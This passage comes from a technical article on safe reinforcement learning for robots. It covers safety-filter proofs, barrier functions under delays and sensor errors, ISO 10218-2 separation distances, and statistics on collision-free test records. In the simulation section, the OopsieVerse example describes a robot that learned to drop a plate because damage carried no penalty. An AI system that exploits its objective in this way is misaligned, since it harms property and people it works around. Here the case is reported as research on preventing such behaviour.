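SOOPER's safety depends heavily on the last assumption. If the real car differs from the simulator by more than engineers allowed for, the prior policy may be unsafe, and SOOPER has no safer policy to fall back on. The weight λ in the safety theorem is also very large. It includes the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99, so even narrow error bars could rule out most exploration. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues instead treat λ as an adjustable setting.

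The physical test used a fast remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tires, despite delays in the motors and the cameras that tracked it. The prior policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car. Wendl and colleagues trained the car in five separate runs, each with a different random seed. By the end, the car earned roughly twice as much reward as with the prior policy, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout.

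In a second version of the experiment, the prior policy came from about ten minutes of real driving, recorded as 25,000 steps. SOOPER again improved on the prior policy while staying within the budget.

The prior policy also helps the robot learn the task. In a simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues used a simple braking policy as the backup instead. The robot stayed within its budget but learned more slowly, even though its learned policy had started from the same trained network. Policies that started from random weights did not learn the task within 200 episodes with either backup.

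### Testing a policy in many possible worlds

SOOPER's uncertainty penalty can make the robot more cautious than necessary. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a set of M sampled models, each a different guess at the true dynamics. Before each episode, their algorithm looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that satisfies

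expected cost in model m ≤ d − Δ, for every m from 1 to M

The margin Δ allows for the difference between the real dynamics and the closest sample. After the episode, the algorithm updates a Gaussian process with the new data and moves any sampled prediction outside the error bars to their edge. This makes the samples more alike, so more policies pass in all of them.

The algorithm also treats exploration as a constraint, requiring the chosen policy to lead through states where the model's total uncertainty exceeds a threshold. If the most rewarding policy already does so, the constraint has no effect. Once no safe policy can meet the threshold, the robot has little left to learn, and the algorithm returns the best safe policy it can find.

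Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the robot executes meets the true budget. They also prove that exploration ends after a finite number of episodes and yields a policy that is nearly optimal among those the robot can reach through gradual, safe changes. As in SOOPER, the disturbances must follow a normal distribution and the designer must know B. At least one policy must also meet the budget by some margin under every model that is plausible at the start.

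The safety proof works only if at least one sample is close to the real dynamics everywhere. The required number of samples is

M ≥ log δ / log( 1 − exp( −n(½B² + φ) ) )

where n is the number of state variables and e^(−φ) is the chance that a random sample of the model's error in one variable stays within the permitted distance of zero. With seven state variables, δ = 0.01, B = 1 and φ = 1, this gives about 167,000 samples.

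Even that figure is optimistic, because φ = 1 means 37% of such samples stay within the permitted distance. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each step has a cost of at most 1, the noise is 0.01 and the initial policy's cost is 1 below the limit. The theorem then requires a sample that matches the real dynamics to within about 0.0000004. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

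The simulations used Gaussian processes with 30 samples, and the tasks were to swing a pendulum and a pole on a cart upright. The algorithm stayed within its budget in every episode, while a version that relied on the average prediction exceeded the budget in both tasks. The main experiments used a fast sampling method that the theory does not cover. The method it does cover also produced no violations in a separate comparison, though again with only 30 samples.

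For the physical experiment, Vignola and colleagues used the same kind of race car and task as Wendl and colleagues. The car has seven state variables and two action variables, but delays make a single measurement unreliable, so the software combined measurements and commands from five time steps into 45 numbers. Gaussian processes are difficult to use with that many inputs, so the researchers used an ensemble of five neural networks.

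A real car first collected 25,000 steps of driving data with a safe but slow policy, then learned for 75 episodes with each of three random seeds. The car earned more reward than it had with the initial policy, and its average cost stayed within the budget. A version that used only the average of the ensemble's cost estimates incurred higher costs during training.

### What a cost budget allows

In both experiments, a car could hit a tire and still meet its safety requirement. Wendl and colleagues define the cost of a time step as

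c = Σᵢ 1[ ‖x − pᵢ‖ < ρᵢ ]·E + 1[ x outside the arena ]

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The car has position x and kinetic energy E, and tire i has centre pᵢ and radius ρᵢ. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so touching a tire at a tenth of the speed counts a hundredth as much. Vignola and colleagues likewise count the kinetic energy lost in collisions. They set the budget at 15, "allowing for minor contacts with the tires".

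This is a sensible cost for a toy car among tires, but it makes the results hard to compare with a zero-collision target. Both teams report the average cost across seeds, which can stay below the budget even if some episodes include hard impacts. An expected cost of at most 15 allows up to one episode in ten to have a cost of 150 or more. Neither team reports how often a car touched a tire.

Lowering the budget to zero would not solve the problem. The sum that SOOPER checks could never be below zero, so the prior policy would always stay in control. In the method of Vignola and colleagues, the margin Δ would push the permitted cost below zero, and no policy could meet it. Assuming normally distributed disturbances is also a problem, because it gives a disturbance of any size some probability, including one that pushes the car into a tire. Both teams leave constraints on individual states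 to future work.

The theorems also do not cover the physical experiments. Both teams' proofs require error bars that contain the true dynamics. The teams derive these error bars from Gaussian processes, but both cars used ensembles. Wendl and colleagues found the ensemble's uncertainty estimates reliable in practice. Vignola and colleagues call their neural network version a heuristic and state that the theorems do not apply to it. The experiments are therefore evidence that pessimism about an uncertain model reduces collisions during real learning, but they do not demonstrate a proven limit on the cost.

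*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) keeps the Gaussian process and uses its error bars to check each action for possible violations. If it finds one, a precomputed backup policy takes over. The paper reports no constraint violations in its experiments. This is closer to the zero-collision aim, but the method again requires a safe backup policy before learning starts.

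### Where expansion stops

Even with perfect data from inside the safe region, a robot may never discover all the states it could safely use. Yang, Zheng and Li studied this limit for deterministic dynamics. Their algorithm, *safe equilibrium exploration*, repeatedly finds the largest region that is safe under every plausible outcome, then uses data from that region and a Lipschitz constant to rule out as many outcomes as possible elsewhere. Repeating these steps never shrinks the region or increases the uncertainty.

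Eventually the process reaches an *equilibrium*, where neither step changes anything. Expanding the region further would require more certainty about the states outside it, which the robot could gain only by leaving the region. The remaining states may be safe, but the robot can't prove it.

In one simulation, the robot was a point that moved along a line, and its actions changed its speed. The system's true Lipschitz constant was 1.73. The table shows how much of the true safe region the robot explored when the algorithm used that constant or a higher one.

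| Lipschitz constant used | Rounds until exploration stopped | Share of the true safe region explored |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.8% |

Overestimating the constant by 10% only slowed exploration, but a 16% overestimate stopped exploration almost immediately. A high constant keeps the proof valid, but each measurement reveals less about neighbouring states. If the first measurements don't show that any new state is safe, the robot stays where it is and collects no new data. An engineer who chooses a high constant as a precaution may therefore prevent the robot from learning.

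The amount of initial knowledge had a similar threshold. When the algorithm started with exact dynamics for states within a radius of 1 of the resting point, the robot explored 0.4% of the safe region. With a radius of 2, it explored all of it. On a simulated pendulum, Yang and colleagues reached only 52% of the safe region with their standard settings, perhaps partly because their algorithm approximates the second step. A simulated unicycle with three state variables reached 96%. The algorithm must go through every combination of state and action on a grid, so it is far too slow for a robot arm.

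Exploration also misses safe regions that are not connected to the one where the robot starts, because it expands outward from the boundary of the known region. If a wheeled robot can drive safely on two platforms with a gap between them, it will explore the platform it starts on and stop at the gap, no matter how much data it collects on that platform.

The same problem arises with policies. Suppose a drone flies forward at a fixed speed and can adjust only how far to the left or right it passes a post. The settings in the middle all lead to a crash, so small, safe changes can never turn a policy that passes on the left into one that passes on the right. The optimality theorem of Vignola and colleagues therefore covers only policies that the robot can reach from a known safe one through an unbroken series of safe policies.

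GoSafeOpt can jump between separate regions of settings, but only if the robot stays close enough to states with a known backup throughout the trial. It could not get the wheeled robot across the gap. According to Yang and colleagues, exploring a separate region requires starting again inside it. Someone would have to carry the robot to the second platform and have a safe policy ready before its first move there.

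## Why a proof can fail on a physical robot

A safety proof applies to a mathematical model of the robot. The barrier function keeps the cart from ever reaching the wall as long as the brakes respond instantly and always slow it at 2 metres per second squared, the distance reading is exact, and the wall stays where it is. A physical cart never meets these conditions perfectly. The table shows how much room the cart needs at 1.5 metres per second, with each row including the errors in the rows above it.

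| Error added | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 56.25 cm |
| The brakes respond 50 milliseconds late, and the cart accelerates at 2 m/s² until then | 71.75 cm |
| The distance reading is up to 2 cm too long | 73.75 cm |
| Worn brakes deliver only 1.6 m/s² | 89.75 cm |
| Instead of a wall, there is a person walking toward the cart at 1.6 m/s | 257.75 cm |

During the delay the cart travels 7.75 centimetres and speeds up to 1.6 metres per second, so braking takes 64 centimetres instead of 56.25. If a filter assumed the shorter distance and braked at the last moment, this delay alone would make the cart hit the wall at 0.79 metres per second, about half its original speed.

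### Control in discrete steps

The proof requires the action to satisfy the barrier condition at every instant, but a computer chooses an action, holds it for a time step T and then chooses again.

Suppose the cart stands still 4 millimetres from the wall and its filter runs 20 times a second. At zero speed, h is not changing whatever the acceleration, so the barrier condition permits full acceleration towards the wall. One step later, the cart has moved 2.5 millimetres and is travelling at 10 centimetres per second. It needs another 2.5 millimetres to stop, but the wall is only 1.5 millimetres away. A filter that acted continuously would have corrected the action as soon as the cart began to move.

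A *sampled-data* barrier function closes this gap with a margin ν:

∇h·(f + gu) + α(h) ≥ ν

The margin covers the most that the condition can worsen before the next step. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive several versions. One uses ν = l·T·Δ, where Δ is the fastest rate at which the state can change and l is a Lipschitz constant for the terms in the condition. Another sets α(h) = γh/T, with γ above 0 and at most 1, and

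ν = ½·T·η

where η limits how quickly ḣ can fall during a step. They prove that this margin is at most half as large as the first.

For the cart, η is 4 metres per second squared. With γ = 1 and 20 steps a second, the condition lets the resting cart accelerate only if it is at least 5 millimetres from the wall, exactly the distance it needs to accelerate for one step and then stop. At 100 steps a second, that distance falls to 0.2 millimetres. A faster loop recovers most of the lost space, if the computer can run it that fast. In simulations, the new conditions allowed a wheeled robot and a spacecraft to complete tasks that an earlier, stricter condition had made impossible.

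*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) instead checks the predicted state at the end of the step. It requires h to stay above its usual limit by at least the amount h could change within one step, which also covers the moments in between. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives a weaker guarantee, that the robot stays inside a slightly enlarged safe set if the errors between samples are small enough. ATACOM's developers also accept small violations, writing in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) that discrete control keeps violations from being exactly zero, although a faster loop can make them very small. Yun and colleagues point out that the proof for PS2-RL, which assumes known dynamics, also needs a control rate fast enough to cover the motion between steps.

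### Late commands

A robot with a delay acts on old measurements and may still be carrying out old commands. In *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020), a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing robot, stayed safe when its filter ran 40 times a second but became unsafe at 20 times a second, and also with a delay of 30 milliseconds. A stricter condition that accounted for both effects restored safety.

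If the delay is known, the software can use the commands it has already sent to predict where the robot will be when the next one takes effect. For the cart, the required distance is 71.75 centimetres if those commands make it accelerate, 63.75 if they let it coast, and 56.25 if they make it brake. The filter then has to reserve the full distance only while the cart is accelerating. If the delay varies, the designer has to plan for the longest delay.

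### Wrong position estimates

A filter can satisfy the barrier condition perfectly for the state it has estimated while the robot is somewhere else. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced a condition that allows for this, and tested it in simulation with a program that estimated a Segway's position and tilt from camera images. If x̂ is the estimated state and the true state is never further than ε from it, the action must satisfy

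∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) + α(h(x̂)) ≥ a + b·‖u‖

with a = (L₁ + L₂)·ε and b = L₃·ε. The constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ are Lipschitz constants of ∇h·f, α(h) and ∇h·g. They limit how much each part of the condition can differ between the estimated state and the true one. The term with ‖u‖ is there because a stronger action magnifies any error in its predicted effect.

If only the cart's distance reading is wrong, by up to 2 centimetres, then with α(h) = h the condition has the same effect as moving the wall 2 centimetres closer. Speed errors require a larger margin. If the speed reading is off by up to 5 centimetres per second, the cart needs less than 4 centimetres of extra stopping distance at 1.5 metres per second, but the condition requires about 14 because it adds up the worst error in each term separately, even though those errors partly cancel.

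Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, combined this condition with a backup policy and ran the first hardware test. A person drove a modified Segway at 1 metre per second toward a line it was not allowed to cross. The robot estimated its position with a camera, and the researchers allowed for errors of up to 40 centimetres. With a standard filter, the robot crossed the line while its estimated position stayed on the safe side. The measurement-robust filter, which ran 250 times a second, kept both the true and estimated positions on the safe side.

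The test shows that the extra terms can correct a dangerous error on real hardware, but it covered one simple movement and no learning. The proof also depends on the error bound and the Lipschitz constants. Cosner and colleagues set some of these constants by sampling states in simulation and using the steepest slope they found, which can be lower than the true maximum. They also note that for some estimates, no action may satisfy the condition, and the filter then has to relax it.

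A constant bias is more dangerous than random noise of the same size, because it doesn't average out. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) simulates a Segway with errors chosen to make it appear further inside the safe set than it is. A Segway that had to work within 40 centimetres of a shelf would need a better position sensor, because the error bound alone could be as large as that gap.

### Slopes, loads and worn parts

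A floor that slopes down toward the wall by 5 degrees reduces the cart's deceleration by 0.85 metres per second squared, so the ideal stopping distance grows from 56 to 98 centimetres. At 12 degrees, the cart can't stop. If an unexpected load makes the cart 25% heavier than in the model, the same braking force slows it at only 1.6 metres per second squared.

The simplest fix is to always assume the worst slope and the heaviest load. The 5-degree slope and the 25% heavier load together reduce braking to about 0.75 metres per second squared, so the cart has to keep about 1.5 metres of distance even when it carries a normal load on a level floor. ATACOM's bound on violations likewise holds only for disturbances up to an assumed size.

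A *disturbance observer* can recover some of this space. It compares the robot's actual motion with the model's prediction and treats the difference as the effect of a disturbance. The filter corrects the barrier condition by that amount and needs a margin only for the remaining error. In *Robust Safe Control Synthesis with Disturbance Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2022), a simulated Segway driving on a 20-degree slope kept its tilt within limits with the observer but exceeded them without it. But an observer can detect a disturbance only after it has affected the motion. If the cart reaches a patch of oil while braking, the estimate comes too late for the filter to allow a longer braking distance. Muraccioli and colleagues had the same difficulty with their humanoid, whose force estimate lagged whenever a foot hit the ground.

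Motor limits are part of the model too. Ames and colleagues built a filter to keep a physical Segway within 15 degrees of upright. The Segway's motors accepted at most 15 volts in either direction, and the researchers accounted for this limit when they constructed the barrier function. A barrier function based on the tilt angle alone would have allowed some combinations of tilt and speed from which the motors could not recover. If a motor wears and delivers less torque per volt, the true safe region shrinks, but the filter continues to use the old one.

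Designers can avoid this by basing the proof on the weakest braking they will tolerate before replacing a part, and by testing the brakes regularly. For the cart, planning for braking of 1.6 metres per second squared instead of 2 adds 16 centimetres to the planned stopping distance.

### Obstacles outside the model

A barrier function protects only against the obstacles it includes. Kiemel's robot arm stopped before it hit the monitor because someone had entered the monitor's new position in the simulator. Such a filter cannot account for a ladder that nobody has entered.

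One remedy is to treat all space as blocked until the sensors confirm it is empty. The robot must then be able to stop within the distance it can see. If the cart can see only 50 centimetres ahead, with the same delay, position error and worn brakes as in the table, its top speed falls from 1.5 to about 1.06 metres per second. Better sensors would restore the speed, but they may still miss transparent objects or thin cables.

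If obstacles can move, the designer also has to assume a maximum speed at which they approach. Even if that assumption is correct, it is not always enough when there are several obstacles. On Robohub, ATACOM's developers compare the robot to prey that can avoid each predator at every step but can eventually be cornered by a group. Preventing this requires planning ahead, or rules that leave the robot a way out.

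### How industrial standards set the distance

Factories face the same errors whenever people work near robots. In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot slows down or stops so that a person can't reach it while it is still moving dangerously. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, explain the required *protective separation distance*:

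S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first term, S_h, is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot moves during its reaction time, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for the distance a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, while Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, it assumes 1.6 metres per second:

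S_h = 1.6·(T_r + T_s)

where T_r is the reaction time and T_s the stopping time.

The last row of the cart's table uses this formula without C. With a reaction time of 0.05 seconds and a stopping time of 1 second, the person's movement adds 168 centimetres, the cart's reaction 7.75, its braking 80 and the position error 2. Almost two thirds of the distance comes from the person's movement, so a designer can gain more by making the robot stop faster than by measuring its position better. According to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, an arm's position error is typically about 0.1 millimetres, which is small enough to ignore.

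C depends on the sensor. A light curtain is a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it. For this sensor, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives C = 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the curtain's resolution, the size of the smallest object it reliably detects. A resolution of 30 millimetres adds 12.8 centimetres.

These formulas used to be in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) included its contents in the current edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot cells. The separation distance now has its own annex, Annex L. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the new edition with the 2011 edition and reports that the formulas are now binding. The new edition also sets minimum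 reliability levels for specific safety functions.

ISO counts laboratories as industrial environments if the public can't enter, so the standard can apply to a research arm that learns beside its operators. It doesn't cover household robots, service robots that the public can approach, or the hazards of robots moving on mobile platforms.

In a typical robot cell, a laser scanner monitors two zones around the robot. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a cell where the robot runs at normal speed while the outer zone is empty. When a person enters the outer zone, the robot slows in proportion to the remaining distance, and it stops when the person reaches the inner zone.

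The formula can also give the robot's highest safe speed for a given distance S from the person. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) writes it as

v_max = √( v_h² + (a·T_r)² − 2a(C − S) ) − a·T_r − v_h

where v_h is the person's speed, a is the robot's braking and C now stands for the uncertainty in the person's position. With a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking of 2.5 metres per second squared and C = 25 centimetres, an arm may move at 1.41 metres per second when the person is 2 metres away. At 1 metre, the limit is 0.56, and at half a metre it is about 1 centimetre per second.

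This caution can prevent a robot from doing most of its work. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) used these values in a simulation with recorded human movements, described in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. In 15,000 seconds, an arm that followed the classical rule completed 41 laps of its task. An arm with a barrier function that used the person's speed and acceleration to predict the smallest distance between them during an emergency stop completed 789. The faster arm was allowed to leave its planned path slightly and reached 93% of its waypoints, compared with 100% for the slower one.

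On a physical UR10e arm, the new barrier value fell below zero when a person moved quickly toward the robot. Sometimes the arm was still moving toward the person at that moment because its motors could not reverse it fast enough. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing C, which would reduce the gain in speed. They say their method mathematically guarantees safety, but the guarantee failed in the hardware test when a person moved less predictably than the model assumes.

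The distance a robot must keep from a person has to change if the hardware does. In a worked example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), the robot first needs about 1.90 metres. Weaker brakes then add 70 cm, an extra 60 milliseconds of reaction time adds 16 cm, and greater sensor uncertainty adds 10 cm, which brings the total to about 2.86 metres. A person standing 2 metres away, previously just far enough, is now 86 cm too close. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, the reaction time must also cover the slowest run of the safety software and the effects of hardware faults.

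The separation rule suits a learning arm because the distance depends on the arm's speed, reaction time and brakes, none of which requires knowledge of the policy. The rule is harder to apply to a humanoid. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride. The researchers could base the distance only on the longest stopping time they had measured, and they don't claim it is certified. If the balancing policy is still learning, each update can make those measurements out of date.

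### Software faults, emergency stops and force limits

Even if the equations are correct, the program that runs them can fail. Parma and colleagues' solver missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about once every eight minutes at 500 cycles a second. Each time, the arm repeated its previous command for one cycle. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels only 3 millimetres in that time, but a frozen program could repeat a dangerous command indefinitely.

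Learning can also slow the safety software if both run on the same computer. For this reason, Liu and colleagues updated their networks only between episodes. A separate safety processor avoids this slowdown. It can also stop the robot when the filter misses several deadlines in a row, though some of these stops will be unnecessary.

Someone can also enter a wrong distance or braking value. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the new ISO 10218-2 requires checksums that reveal changes to safety settings, as well as protection against unauthorized access. The learning program should not be able to change these settings either.

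Emergency stops provide protection when the filter is wrong. If a filter fails in 1 of 10,000 episodes and an independent stop fails in 1 of 1,000 cases where it is needed, both fail in about 1 of 10 million episodes. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent. If the filter and the automatic stop use the same camera, a dirty lens can disable both.

A person at a stop button is independent of the software but often too slow to prevent the first impact. If the person takes half a second to react, the cart travels 75 centimetres before it begins to brake. The button can still end a run in which the robot keeps pushing against something. Cutting the power to a walking robot can make it fall, so the stop may have to include a controlled crouch or a support harness.

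Force limits reduce the harm when contact does happen. For a brief impact, *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* gives the speed limit

v_max = (F_max/√k)·√(1/m_r + 1/m_h)

where F_max is the highest permitted force, k is the stiffness of the contact, and m_r and m_h are the moving masses of the robot and the body part. With a force limit of 100 newtons, a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre and masses of 10 and 5 kilograms, the robot may move at 0.55 metres per second. The formula assumes that the body part can move away. If the robot can trap a hand against a table, its motors also need a limit on how hard they push.

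ISO 10218-2 lists force and pressure limits for 29 body regions and requires measuring the actual contact. Hartmann and colleagues expect separation monitoring to remain the better choice for many fast tasks, because force limits keep the robot slow even when nobody is near. These limits also don't ensure that a delicate gripper survives the impact.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a robot completes 3,000 independent episodes without a collision. If its true collision rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Higher rates would make it even less likely, so 1 in 1,000 is the 95% upper bound on the collision rate. In general, the bound after n trials without an event is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

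A robot at that upper bound would average three collisions in its next 3,000 episodes, with a 95% chance of at least one. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a collision rate of no more than 1 in 60,000 episodes. Showing this by testing alone would take 180,000 episodes without a collision, or 60 days at the air hockey arm's pace. One collision during the test would raise the total to about 285,000 episodes.

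*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm. A robot's log that records only emergency stops will omit light contacts. The episodes also may not be independent. Thousands of shots on the same table, with the same puck and new brakes, reveal little about a different table or worn brakes.

Learning weakens the evidence further, because the episodes don't all test the same policy. If a robot used 30 policies for 100 episodes each, the last policy's 100 collision-free episodes give an upper bound of about 3% on its collision rate. If the policy changes after every episode, each version is tested only once, and its upper bound is 95%. The full collision-free record still gives an upper bound on the average collision rate of the policies that produced it, but the next update could make the policy much worse.

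To get a bound for the final policy, researchers can stop the learning and test that policy for another 3,000 episodes. If learning resumes, the count starts again. Evidence about an unchanged filter still applies after the policy changes, but only for the kinds of actions that earlier policies proposed. A policy that has since learned to hit the puck harder may bring the arm closer to its limits at higher speeds, and the filter has never had to stop the arm under those conditions.

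## Reducing damage without a proof

Most learning robots today have no safety proof. Their engineers rely on simpler precautions, such as letting the robot crash in a simulator first, keeping the real one in a small workspace, limiting its force, or training a second program to predict failures. Without a proof, only measurements can show how much damage a precaution prevents, and many studies measure task performance but not how often the robot collides with something.

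### Training in simulation

A simulated crash wastes only the time it takes to restart the episode. Simulators can also run many robots at once. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained 4,096 simulated copies of the Unitree G1 humanoid in parallel on one graphics card.

When damage carries no penalty, however, a policy can learn destructive behavior. In *OopsieVerse* (2026), a simulated robot held a plate above a counter and had to place it on a target. When rewarded only for the task, it learned to drop the plate, because that was the quickest way to reduce the distance to the target. After the researchers added a penalty for simulated damage, the robot put the plate down more gently.

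The *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between a simulator's behavior and the real robot's, brings back the risk of damage when the policy moves to hardware. It only caused the air hockey arm to miss shots, but a small error in foot placement could make a humanoid fall.

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, each develop a controller that pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, both in simulation and on real robots. All three succeeded in simulation, and two reached 95% success in about two hours. Two of the three failed on real robots, although they could test and revise their programs there. Friction and the block's movements varied between trials in ways that the simulator did not reproduce.

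A common remedy is *domain randomization*, which varies properties such as friction and mass during training so that the policy learns to handle a range of conditions. The method helps if the real robot's conditions fall within that range.

### A barrier used only during training

Yang and colleagues wanted a humanoid that avoids obstacles without a safety filter, because noisy position estimates make a filter hard to use on a real robot. They therefore used a barrier filter only in simulated training. The filter corrects each unsafe velocity that the policy proposes, and an extra reward term teaches the policy to need fewer corrections:

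r = min( ∇h·v + αh, 0 ) + exp( −‖v − v_safe‖² / σ² ) − 1

Here v is the proposed velocity, v_safe is the filtered one, and σ sets how quickly the penalty grows. The first part is negative if the proposal breaks the barrier condition. The rest falls from 0 toward −1 as the correction gets larger.

Suppose the robot is half a metre from an obstacle, with α = 1 and σ = 0.5, so the filter limits its approach to 0.5 metres per second. The reward is −0.60 for a proposal of 0.8 metres per second and −1.56 for one of 1.2, although the robot moves at 0.5 in both cases. With the filter alone, both proposals would get the same reward, as with the cart near the wall.

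To find out which part of the method matters, Yang and colleagues trained four versions of a policy for a simulated point robot, which had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They tested each version in 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
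| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter came to depend on it so much that it did worse without the filter than a policy with no safety training. The safety reward prevented most of this dependence. In tests without the filter, the two policies trained with the reward differed by less than a percentage point, which could be chance. The filter's contribution was clearer when the researchers added random errors to the robot's velocity, with results of 91.7% for training with both the filter and the reward and 87.6% for the reward alone. The filter also prevented violations during training and sped up learning, but in a simulator only the faster learning saves money.

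Removing the filter from the best version raised its failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, even though the policy had learned the constraint well.

Yang and colleagues used one barrier to train the G1 to keep its body away from obstacles and another to train it to keep its swinging foot from hitting the next stair. They ran the policies on the physical robot without a filter. The robot found obstacles with a depth camera, treated them as cylinders and steered around them even when its commands directed it into one. It climbed stairs without seeing them, using only measurements of its own joints and movement. These included 14-centimetre steps made of wooden pallets, concrete stairs outdoors, and steps 30 centimetres high. On the highest steps, a policy trained without the barrier caught its feet and stumbled.

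These runs show that the behavior can transfer to a real humanoid, but Yang and colleagues report no success rate for them, so we can't tell how often the robot would hit something.

The method's theorem doesn't fill that gap. It states that after k steps of length Δt,

h_k ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ·h₀ − μ/(αΔt)

where μ is the largest error from treating h as a straight line during one step. The last term means that h can fall slightly below zero, although the possible violation shrinks as the steps get shorter. The theorem assumes an active filter and a point whose velocity the software sets directly. A G1 moves by joint torques, and once the filter is gone, no program checks whether its actions satisfy the barrier condition. Another policy update could also undo what it has learned, so a robot that continued to learn on hardware would need the filter back.

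### Human supervisors

For tasks that depend on the details of contact, such as pushing a plug into a socket, many researchers train on the real robot. In HIL-SERL, a widely used method, an operator watches the robot and takes over when it gets stuck or is about to do something unsafe. The robot then learns from both the operator's corrections and its own attempts (*UniIntervene++*, 2026).

Operators tend to intervene often at first and less as the policy improves. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) describes this pattern for a robot that installs building parts. The human installer takes over when the robot is about to enter a state it could not easily recover from, such as when a suction grip becomes unstable or a part jams during insertion, but leaves minor inefficiencies alone.

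Some supervisors intervene for reasons other than safety. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. These figures measure task progress, not how well people prevent collisions. But a supervisor who watches for stalled progress may overlook a robot moving quickly toward a wall.

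*UniIntervene++* transfers most of the supervisor's work to a learned program, which decides when to intervene, what to do and when to return control. A human can still take over as a last resort for safety.

### One demonstration and a small workspace

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the operator's interventions with fixed rules. Before training, a person demonstrates the task once, keeping a safe distance from obstacles. Their system, AutoSERL, uses the recorded path in three ways:

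- If the gripper is more than 2 centimetres from the part of the path it should have reached, a motion planner brings it back to within 5 millimetres. The planner ignores points that the robot has already passed.
- If the gripper makes less than 5 millimetres of progress in 20 steps near the target object, the software moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
- Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than 10 interventions, the software switches both rules off for the rest of training.

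The workspace is also very small. For the plug and USB tasks, the gripper can move 3 centimetres to each side, 16 down and 1 up from its starting point, and turn only about half a degree in any direction. A bad action can still jam a plug, but it can't swing the arm into a person across the room.

The researchers trained a Franka arm and a UR5 arm on six tasks. AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test episodes of each task. The table compares its training time with HIL-SERL's. It also gives the success rate of SERL, the same learning software without interventions, after training for as long as AutoSERL.

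| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL | SERL's successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 min | 6 min | 20 of 50 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 min | 8 min | 0 of 50 |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 min | 60 min | 6 of 50 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 48 min | 0 of 50 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min | 0 of 50 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 min | 45 min | 0 of 50 |

Fifty successes in a row are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Every test also started from the same position and measured whether the finished policy could do the task. Liu and colleagues show photographs of the arm stuck in each of the six tasks, but give no count of jams, hard contacts or damaged parts during training.

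An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that a precaution can create a new danger. When they kept the rule that pulls the gripper toward the path but removed the recovery rule, the robot learned less well than with no interventions, because the first rule sometimes led it into positions where it got stuck. The rules also can't account for an obstacle that wasn't there during the demonstration. The researchers acknowledge that one recorded path is not enough for tasks that can go wrong in many ways. A person must also judge whether each attempt has succeeded, so training isn't fully unattended.

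### Unattended robots with limited force

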